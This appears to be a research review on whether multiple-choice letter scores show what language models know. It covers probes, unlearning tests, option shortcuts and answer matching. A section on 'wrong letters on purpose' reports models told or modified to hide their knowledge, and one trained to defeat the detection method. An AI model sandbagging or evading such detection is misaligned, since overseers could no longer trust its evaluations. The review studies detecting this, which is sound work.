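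The researchers conclude that the model represents the right answer and its upcoming output along separate directions. But some of the correlation may come from the method. For example, Qwen is right on 91% of ARC-Challenge questions, so the two probes train on labels that are 91% identical and should learn similar weights. The two signals are also less separate than the almost right angles between their subspaces suggest, because a measure of how similarly the subspaces arrange the same examples gave 0.4–0.8, against 0.2 or less for random subspaces.

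Their intervention, KAPPA, edits the hidden state so that the prediction probe reads the knowledge probe's scores from it:

h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (s_know − s_pred)

Here h is the original state, W holds the prediction probe's weights, and s_know and s_pred are the two probes' scores for the options. Suppose the prediction probe gives Sydney 3 and Canberra 1, while the knowledge probe gives Sydney 1 and Canberra 3. KAPPA makes the smallest change to h that brings the prediction probe's scores to 1 and 3 as well, and the later layers run on the edited state. In the main experiments, the change was much stronger than in this example because the researchers first multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when editing one layer, or by 10 when editing several.

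Editing six layers with KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen's rose from 58.8% to 64.1%, well short of its probe's 80.1%. Accuracy on MMLU STEM barely changed. The TruthfulQA gains show that the edited directions influence the answer, but not that the probe detects knowledge. KAPPA pushes the model toward the probe's answer, so accuracy would also rise if the probe had learned a shortcut that works on TruthfulQA.

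The researchers also tried the KAPPA edit on a harder test, in which Qwen 2.5 7B saw no options and wrote free-form answers that GPT-4o-mini graded. The probes had been trained on lettered or numbered questions. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, stayed about level on BBQ-Age (89.7% to 89.9%) and fell slightly on GSM8k (91.6% to 90.7%). The one clear gain is small, and it isn't obvious what a score for "option 2" means when there is no list.

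A model can also fail both the letter test and the knowledge probe on a problem that it is able to solve. On GSM8k, Qwen gets 91.6% right when it writes its answer but only 47.8% when it has to pick an option immediately, and the probe reaches just 50.3%. The answer mostly isn't in the hidden state at that point, presumably because the model needs to write out the steps to find it.

### What else could the probe have learned?

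A probe trained on correct labels will use anything in the hidden state that predicts them, including patterns in the dataset. About half of BBQ's questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, because the passage doesn't identify which of two people the question is about. Llama chooses this option only 13–27% of the time, while the probes choose it 38–51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama detects when the passage leaves the question open but is biased toward a definite answer. However, a probe could also gain many points just by learning that "undetermined" is right more often than Llama picks it. This can't explain all of the probes' accuracy, since always choosing "undetermined" would score only about 50% and the probes reach 78–89%, but it could account for much of their advantage over Llama.

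TruthfulQA is even more vulnerable. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains why. The benchmark's creators designed it for free-form answers and wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of one another. The multiple-choice version originally scored the text of each answer separately, but testers later began to show models the whole list, which often lets a model succeed by picking the odd one out. For example, if three options describe different disasters that follow from swallowing a seed and the fourth is "nothing happens", the fourth is a good guess even without the question.

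The decision tree's 79.6% is close to the knowledge probes' 76.3% and 80.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because Park and colleagues used four options per question and the original has five or six. But the shortcut is strong enough to be a serious rival explanation for the 20-point gap. A model that has read the list could represent where the odd option is, and a linear probe could combine that with the model's own preference, even if the hidden state contained nothing about whether the option is true.

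The creators responded with a two-option version, which removes the odd one out but not every cue. According to *Judging by the Cover* (2026), true and false answers in this version still differ in style, and a logistic regression on six text features, including negation, hedging and word count, can tell them apart without the question. A tendency to hedge or deny would also help with free-form answers about misconceptions, so even KAPPA's small gain on those answers could partly reflect style.

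Park and colleagues redrew the wrong options for the TruthfulQA test questions ten times, and Llama's accuracy averaged 73.7% with KAPPA and 56.4% without it. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky set of options. But the new false answers would have much the same style as the old ones, so the probes could still be relying on style. KAPPA also helped when the probes were trained on only 10% of the training data, which would be expected whether they use knowledge or a simple shortcut.

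They also tried probes from one dataset on another. Most of these transfers had little effect, but one that worked was from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age, where agreement between the model and the knowledge probe rose by 5.7 points. One dataset had four numbered options and the other had three lettered ones, so the probe cannot have been reading only particular labels. But a model scores better on both datasets by rejecting a tempting definite answer, so the probe could have carried over a preference for cautious options.

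Poor transfer doesn't prove that a probe learned a shortcut, either. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generally fail on tasks they weren't trained on. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic answers failed on all five, but training on all the kinds of data together produced directions that worked on every kind. A general signal may therefore exist even when a probe trained on one dataset misses it.

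The most useful missing control is a probe trained on hidden states from prompts that list the options but omit the question. If it also reached about 76% on TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe's score would be weak evidence of what the model knows. A second control would train a probe on arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe of this size can learn by itself. Park and colleagues report neither control, so their 20 points are best read as an upper estimate of how often a linear probe can find a right answer in the last state that the model fails to use.

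### Reading the choice from an attention head

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found a way to read an unexpressed answer without training any weights. For a given attention head, they score each option by the dot product of the head's query at the last position and its key at the line break after that option. The head uses nearly the same query-key score to set its attention, but the researchers compute it before the model applies its rotary position encoding, so the distance to the option doesn't affect the score. They take the highest-scoring option as the head's answer.

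They chose the best head for each dataset on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Every list also included "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never right. These are the accuracies for two Llama 3.1 base models, with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | 8B, letter | 8B, best head | 70B, letter | 70B, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% | 72.9% | 75.9% |
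| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% | 91.3% |
| HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% | 69.5% | 85.2% |
| HaluDialogue (replies in a dialogue) | 51.5% | 56.1% | 18.9% | 68.7% |

The 70B model's answer letters were right 18.9% of the time on HaluDialogue, about what guessing among six options would give, while one of its heads picked the right reply more than two-thirds of the time. On MMLU, however, Llama 3 70B's best head scored 74.5%, slightly below the 75.3% for its answer letters.

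This method is much less able to learn a dataset's quirks than a trained probe is. The researchers fit nothing except the choice of a head, and Llama 3.1 8B has only 1,024 heads. They also selected heads using synthetic questions that only ask which option is a given word, and averaged the heads' scores. These heads did very well on MMLU and CosmosQA, though less well on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue. Since the researchers chose them without using any facts, their success on MMLU can't come from regularities in its answer key.

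A head may still follow a shortcut that the model itself learned. The largest gain is on HaluDialogue, which comes from HaluEval, a benchmark that TurnTrout also advises against using. Part of the gain also arises because the model needed help with the format or had a letter bias, rather than because it had knowledge it couldn't express in letters. Solved examples in the prompt closed part of the gap, and with them, correcting the letters with PriDe did slightly better than the head in some tests. On MMLU, where shortcuts are less of a worry, the gain is about 3 points, which fits the small gaps that Park and colleagues found on MMLU subjects.

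Llama 3.1 8B does depend on heads of this kind, since disabling those that scored above chance reduced its accuracy nearly to the level of guessing. Tulchinskii and colleagues think later layers sometimes override what these middle-layer heads have selected.

### Low scores after unlearning

Developers use unlearning to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as facts that would help someone make a biological weapon. To test whether it worked, researchers often give the model multiple-choice questions on the topic and treat low accuracy at choosing the right letter as a sign that the knowledge is gone. Others then fine-tune the model briefly. If its accuracy recovers, they conclude that the knowledge was still in the model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which accuracy on a biology test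 fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning, then rose to 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples from outside the material to be forgotten.

Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of test with both letter scoring and text scoring. Fine-tuned models tended to return to their original accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, where recovery was especially poor after an unlearning method called negative preference optimization (NPO). Fine-tuning may therefore have restored the ability to pick the right letter without restoring the ability to produce the answer. The low letter score wasn't good evidence that the model had lost the knowledge, but the score's recovery doesn't show that the model can use that knowledge in other ways.

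The same thing happened when researchers left the model unchanged and searched for a string of text that raised its scores when placed before each question. With such a string, a model got 53.9% of the biology questions right by letter but only 26.3% when Feng and colleagues checked what it wrote.

Attempts to recover a model's knowledge can also add to it. Phi-1.5, a small model, came out before anyone wrote a set of questions about invented authors, so it can't have known the answers. But fine-tuning it on questions about some of the authors improved its accuracy on questions about the others. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, as TruthfulQA's options do.

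An added string could in principle carry answers too. One string in an earlier study had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and the model using it got nearly 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions right. Feng and colleagues compare the information involved:

string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

right answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string is long enough to encode those answers, but it probably doesn't, because the search for it used fewer than ten questions. Still, a string can raise letter scores on a model that has unlearned nothing. Feng and colleagues optimized one on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that had memorized the test, and it raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

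Even the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on how researchers score the answers. Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer, and counted a success if that text was short enough. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other letters, NPO and another method, RMU, both reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU mostly reduced the success rate but NPO increased it. Depending on the scoring rule, a researcher could conclude from the same models that NPO had removed a little knowledge, a lot or none.

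### Wrong letters on purpose

A model can also give a wrong letter because its prompt or its training leads it to hide what it knows. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tested whether the right option can still be identified from the model's hidden states in that case. The method takes the hidden state at the last token of each option. It then averages the difference between the right option's state and those of the wrong options, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. This average gives a direction, and on a new question, the option whose state lies furthest along it is taken to be the one the model recognizes.

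When eight open models were told to answer against what they knew, the method still picked the right option in 70–87% of cases, compared with 28–40% on questions the models didn't know and 25% for guessing. It picked the right option in 93% and 90% of cases for two versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had modified to hide their abilities. For all these models, a low letter score would have badly understated what the model knew.

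Dingeto ran two controls that address doubts about knowledge probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that when a model answers honestly, the right option is also the one it is about to output, so a probe trained only on honest answers could be tracking either. Dingeto therefore trained the direction on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, where the right option and the output differ. The direction tracked the right option. A probe for two-option questions had scored 98.5% by reading the model's output and reversing it, but it fell to chance on this test.

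The other control used only the text of the options. For a model trained to hide its knowledge, this control found the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 82% for the hidden states, a difference too large for style cues to explain.

Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options, which excludes the close questions where a single letter is least reliable. The method also can't distinguish knowledge that unlearning has erased from knowledge the model never had. When Dingeto trained a model specifically to defeat the method, accuracy fell to the level of unknown questions, so failing to find an answer doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

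The method rarely found the right option for unknown questions, which are those a model got wrong in at least one rotation while answering honestly. Park and colleagues likewise found almost nothing extra when they used probes on MMLU STEM. So if a model can handle the format, has no reason to hide its answer and still gives a wrong letter in most rotations of a factual question, it probably lacks the knowledge. This evidence comes from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and it doesn't extend to problems that a model could solve by writing out the steps.

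## Does a right letter mean the model solved the problem?

A model can pick the right letter while knowing less than that suggests, just as it can pick the wrong letter despite knowing the answer. A model that answers B to the Australia question may know the capital, or it may have picked B in a way that wouldn't help it name the city without the options.

### Routes that bypass the question

The simplest way for a model to get the right letter without solving the problem is a lucky guess. Rotating the options catches most lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random each time would be right in all four rotations only once in 256 tries. But rotation doesn't catch shortcuts based on the content of the options, because they lead to the same option in any order.

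A model can choose the right letter by elimination. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra. A model that knows the first three are state capitals, and assumes the national capital is a different city, can pick Canberra without knowing anything about it. If it can rule out only two of the cities and guesses between the other two, it will still be right half the time.

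A model can also work backwards from the options:

> What is the cube root of 12,167? A. 17 B. 21 C. 23 D. 29

Without the options, the model has to find a number whose cube is 12,167. If it sees the four options, it only has to cube each one and check which fits. It can even work out just the last digits of the cubes, which are 3, 1, 7 and 9. Only 23 can be right, because its cube ends in 7, as 12,167 does.

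Sometimes a model can pick the right answer from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a science question that asks which item would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options and correctly chose the engine, because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

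### How much the options give away

Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models the answer choices from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark SuperGPQA without the questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, a model's guess at the missing question matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time when it chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. A model's written reasoning may not describe how it chose, although these texts passed three standard checks, including whether they mentioned cues that the researchers had planted.

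A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question can still be using relevant knowledge. If it sees only the options "Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth", guesses that the question is about Australia's capital and picks Canberra, it does know the capital.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the options alone reveal about the right answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on the options from questions not used in training. The last column below converts its accuracy to a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

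| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Share of the way from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, partly to reduce this problem. These figures show that the cues exist, but a model that can see the question may not use them. It would also have to find them without special training, and Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from MMLU-Pro's options alone before Chandak and colleagues trained it.

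### Showing the options before or after the reasoning

Changing when the options appear shows how much models rely on them. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Some prompts showed the options from the start, some let the model reason about the question before showing the options and asking it to choose, and some never showed them.

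Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30–40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to write an answer without seeing the options. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

Luck explains part of the gap. A model that can solve half the questions and guesses on the rest would score 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 62.5% on a four-option test. But nearly every model scored higher with the options than without them, even after its score without them was adjusted for guessing. Models sometimes calculated a wrong answer and picked the closest option, but this happened in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

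When the options appeared only after the reasoning, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models could answer in writing. This suggests that much of the gain comes from reasoning about the options. The researchers estimated the part of it that requires both the question and the options:

gain = (options from the start − options only) − (options after reasoning − 1/k)

Each term in words is an accuracy, and k is the number of options. For "options after reasoning", a question also counts as right if the model's written answer was right, even if it then chose the wrong letter. If the three accuracies are 80%, 35% and 60% on a four-option test, the gain is (80 − 35) − (60 − 25) = 10 points. The gain was positive for all but one of the models tested this way. The correction is rough because a model may be able to properly solve some questions that it can also answer from the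 options alone.

In the ICML study, the weakest reasoning model did better with only the options than the strongest non-reasoning model. Balepur and colleagues found a smaller effect: having a model reason first significantly raised its options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when it also saw the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer hardly helped. The two results are compatible because the ICML study compared different models, while Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself. Reasoning models may be better at using options mostly because of their training rather than what they write on a particular question.

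### Harder wrong options

One remedy is to write more tempting wrong options. MMLU-Pro was an attempt to do this, using GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. The ICML study measured how far models got from guessing to perfect accuracy when they saw the options without the question. Most models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU by this measure, but most non-reasoning models still got about 5–10% of the way on MMLU-Pro. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

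Chandak and colleagues' trained model got 34% of the way to perfect on MMLU-Pro, against 19% on the other benchmark. They suspect that the growing use of machine-written options makes the problem worse. Each of these options can be plausible, but they may share a style that distinguishes them from the right answer. A model trained on thousands of examples can learn that style, which may be why the trained model gained from MMLU-Pro's extra options while most of the prompted models didn't.

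### What a wrong option says about the error

Test writers often base wrong options on common mistakes, so that a student's letter shows what went wrong. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* warns that a language model's choice is often misleading about its mistake. Suppose the cube-root question includes 29 as option D because a particular slip leads students to that number. A model that calculates 27, doesn't find it in the list and picks the closest number also answers D, although it made a different mistake. If it had calculated 24, picking the closest number would have given it the right letter.

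A model can also reason correctly and choose the wrong letter. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports that in about 9% of a Llama model's multiple-choice outputs, the calculation was valid but the model chose the wrong option, for example after converting units incorrectly. When the right choice was "none of the above", some models kept recalculating until they got one of the listed numbers.

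A model that chooses a wrong option hasn't necessarily rejected the right one. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), researchers took questions that models had got wrong and asked the models to mark every option that could be correct. When the models marked more than one, the right option was among them 79–94% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models considered it correct, but less so than the option they had chosen. Part of this could be chance, since a model that marks its original wrong choice and two of the other three options at random will include the right one two-thirds of the time.

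### Grading written answers instead

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the tested model's free-form answer means the same as a reference answer. They tried this on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose written answers a program can check. The table shows how well each way of scoring Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program on individual problems, measured by Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

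| Scoring method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Text scoring, options not shown | 0.07 |

In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false positives, where the model chose the right option but couldn't write the answer itself. Judging the options separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to answer matching's 52%, but the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved. A score can therefore be about right overall and still be a poor guide to individual questions. Text scoring did worst, but it gives the model no room to do the working these problems need, so the result may not apply to short factual questions.

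People graded written answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models doing answer matching agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, while multiple-choice scoring agreed much less. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points and changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while some open models dropped, including a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

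Answer matching doesn't work for every multiple-choice question, because many don't make sense without their options or have several acceptable answers. Removing these questions cut the benchmarks by more than half and raised the proportion of science and mathematics questions.

Removing the options doesn't always change how models rank. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC News stories. On 850 model-question pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70–71% without them, but the models ranked in the same order. Weaker models mostly lost more, up to 22 points, so the options had narrowed the gaps between models' scores. The ranking was much easier to preserve here than in Chandak and colleagues' test, because there were six models instead of 17 and some of the six were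 far apart to begin with.

With web search turned off, the chatbots still got 51–61% of the multiple-choice news questions right, although the stories were newer than their training data. Guessing would give 20%. They probably knew some of the answers as background facts, but they must have got many of the others by judging which option was most plausible.

### When recognition is knowledge

Like people, models can recognize a name they fail to recall. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o who wrote 9,108 academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, it almost never named the authors, but it picked the right author list from four options about 84% of the time (79% after correcting for guessing). The researchers conclude that the model fails to name these authors mostly because it can't retrieve the names, rather than because it never learned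 them.

The wrong lists in that test came from other papers in the same field, so a model might have ruled some out from general clues. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried wrong lists that differed from the right one by a single author, and accuracy hardly changed. But if each wrong list replaces a different author, the right list overlaps most with the others, and a model could find it without the paper's title. Accuracy fell when the substitute was a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed far above chance. This is better evidence of recognition, and running the test without the titles would strengthen it.

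Models can recognize flaws in their own answers too. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write as people did between 1831 and 1930. They then showed each model its own low-scoring answers, each paired with a genuine answer from the period. Reasoning models chose the genuine answer 71–84% of the time (chance is 50%). They evidently know things about historical writing that they fail to use when they write, though they may partly be recognizing the general style of machine-written text. Underwood and colleagues wanted to measure how well models write, so they took this result as a reason not to use multiple choice.

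Whether recognition should count depends on what the model is for. A model that recognizes the right authors could help check a bibliography, even if nobody should trust it to write one. Choosing between possible diagnoses and reviewing somebody else's proof also start from existing candidates, and ruling out bad ones is part of all these tasks. But being able to pick the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen isn't useful for any of them.

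A simple check is to keep the options and change the question. A model that picks Canberra as Australia's capital should switch to Sydney when asked for the largest city. If it relied only on a cue in the options, it would make the same choice both times.

### Screening questions before tracing a circuit

Shortcuts matter for interpretability because researchers often trace circuits only on questions that the model answers correctly. The model may have reached some of those answers by elimination or from a cue in the options, so the circuit may perform elimination rather than recall the fact. Moving the right answer from A to B wouldn't reveal this, since the model's letter would move with the option however the model chose it. The risk of shortcuts is fairly small for the color questions in earlier sections, because the prompt states the answer and the list of colors gives little away, but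 it is much greater for ARC questions.

Researchers can screen for this by also running each question without its options and each set of options without its question. They should run these tests on the model they plan to study, since models differ in how well they exploit options. They should also rotate the options to filter out lucky guesses. The table shows how to interpret the results for a question that the model gets right in its ordinary form.

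| Options only | Free-form | Likely source of the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Knowledge or a solution that the model can produce by itself |
| Right | Right | Knowledge, a cue in the options or both |
| Right | Wrong | A cue, or recognition after guessing the question |
| Wrong | Wrong | Recognition, elimination, working backwards or luck |

Questions in the first row are the best ones for studying how a model uses what it knows, but the letter and the free-form answer may still come from different computations. For example, a model that can calculate a cube root may work backwards when it sees four candidates. Screening also leaves fewer questions, and probably easier ones. The last row is worth keeping as a separate set. If a circuit found on first-row questions works equally well there, it probably covers a step common to both sets, such as turning the chosen option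 into a letter.

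## Does the top letter match what the model writes, and how sure it is?

Letter scoring can pick a different answer from the one the model would write in reply to the same prompt. It compares only replies that start with an answer letter, but the model in the invented Australia case would usually start with "The".

Chat models often begin with "Sure!", work through the problem first or refuse to answer, so their first token can have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, a 2026 paper, reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its usual opening token a probability of 0.995 on math word problems. When the researchers made it start with less likely tokens, it solved about as many problems. Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be the model's answer. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering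 via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that starts "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is just the first word of the sentence.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) still reads only the first token, on the grounds that parsing text is "brittle to formatting, casing, and verbosity".

### How often the letter and the reply disagree

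Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the top letter with the written reply. They gave six chat models MMLU questions and 414 opinion-survey questions about public issues. For each question, they recorded the letter with the highest logit at the start of the reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option the written reply chose. They compared the top letters with the written replies on the options chosen, refusals, the distribution of choices over the letters, and consistency when the options changed order.

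On the survey questions, the top letter did not match the reply 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. The table shows the results on MMLU, where the models were told to give only a single letter.

| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
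| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions. For Mistral 7B v0.1, their accuracies differ by only 0.8 points, but they give different answers to about one question in seven. These disagreements may not matter much for a benchmark average, but they do matter to a researcher tracing how the model answered a particular question.

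Refusals caused much of the disagreement on the survey questions. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Letter scoring doesn't show refusals, because one of the letters always has the highest logit. This is a flaw if the goal is to measure what a user would see, but the top letter may still show which option the model favors.

A strict instruction to start with a single letter, instead of just a request to select an option, partly reduced the disagreement between top letters and written answers on survey questions for five of the six models. Adding a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" worked less well than the strict instruction for five models. With the sample, Llama 2 70B's top letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

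In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model's top letter or its written answer is more stable when the prompt changes. They measured variation by the entropy of the model's choices, which is 0 if it always picks the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two. When the options changed order, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for the top letter and 0.68 for the written answer. Gemma 7B's was 0.87 and 0.56, and Mistral 7B v0.2's was 0.52 for both. Llama's and Gemma's written answers were also more stable than their top letters when the prompt contained typos or swapped words. Mistral's written answers were very slightly less stable than its top letters, partly because a written answer can also refuse or reject every option.

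For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, whose letters and replies disagreed more than half the time, the written answers showed less bias than letters corrected with PriDe. Some of the letter bias found in chat models may therefore have little effect on what they write. Part of the problem is that researchers read the logits at the first token of the reply, but Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma 7B usually repeats "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading the logits one or two tokens later made the letters slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

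In some newer models, the top letter almost always matches the written answer when the prompt asks for a letter. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 240 reading-comprehension questions. The two matched whenever the reply contained an identifiable answer.

### Written answers can be hard to read

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies that eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave to MMLU questions. They checked how well automatic methods agreed with those readers. The table gives Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. xFinder, used here in its 8-billion-parameter version, is a language model trained to extract answers from replies.

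| Prompt | Letter scoring | Matching rules | xFinder | Human readers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format required | 74.7 | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason step by step | – | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Fixed answer format | 94.1 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five solved examples | 90.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Requiring a fixed format brings letter scoring much closer to the written answers, but it can make those answers less accurate. On science and mathematics questions, with xFinder used to extract the written answers, the models' average accuracy was 43.6% with a fixed format, 46.1% without one and 47.2% with step-by-step reasoning.

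Some replies don't contain a single clear answer. One correctly stated that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". People marked replies like this as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually accepted the final letter. In a test set of such replies, xFinder flagged only 1.9% of those whose conclusion contradicted their reasoning and 10.9% of those that argued for several answers.

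An extractor may also answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote ambiguous replies that did not settle on any option, and a smaller version of xFinder still named one in up to 96.9% of cases. The larger version did so less often, but up to 89.9% of the options it named were correct, far more than guessing would explain. A model's score can therefore include correct answers that came from the extractor's knowledge.

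### Starting the reply for the model

Another remedy is pre-filling. The researcher puts words such as "The correct answer is:" at the start of the model's reply and reads the letter logits right after them. Cappelletti and colleagues tried this on eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with the words "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". These are the MMLU results for four of them:

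| Model | Top token is a letter: before | After | Accuracy by letter: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Gemma 2 always began its replies with "The", and its letter logits were nearly useless until the researchers started the reply for it. Llama 3.1 also rarely began with a letter, but its letter logits still picked the right option 63% of the time. A low probability of starting with a letter is therefore a reason to suspect the letter logits, but it doesn't prove that they are uninformative.

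Pre-filling isn't always necessary, and it can lower accuracy. Telling Gemma 2 to answer only with one of the options raised its accuracy to 70.2%, nearly as much as pre-filling did. On one benchmark about moral choices, pre-filling lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

On most benchmarks, pre-filled letters were about as accurate as written replies, although the replies did better on mathematics problems and the harder ARC questions. But the researchers compared overall accuracy, not individual answers, and the Mistral results show that such a comparison can miss many disagreements.

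Pre-filling, originally a trick for getting models past their refusals, also changes the task. The model has to continue a reply that has already started to give an answer, so it can't easily refuse, object to the options or do any working first. For example, if a model would have cubed each option in a cube-root problem before choosing one, the letter it gives after pre-filling shows which option it favors without that work. This is useful for studying what the model can work out before it writes anything, but the letter may not match the answer a user would get.

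### What outsiders can't measure

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities of answer options. Marcuzzo and colleagues could get log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but none for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some log-probabilities.

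Pre-filling is becoming harder too. Some Claude models return an error if the user supplies the start of a reply, according to Anthropic's documentation. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) lists Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 among them.

For many leading models, then, outsiders can't measure how often the top letter matches the reply. They can ask the same question many times and count the answers, but those counts reflect everything the model writes before it answers, so they can't replace the logits at the start of the reply.

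### Are the probabilities right?

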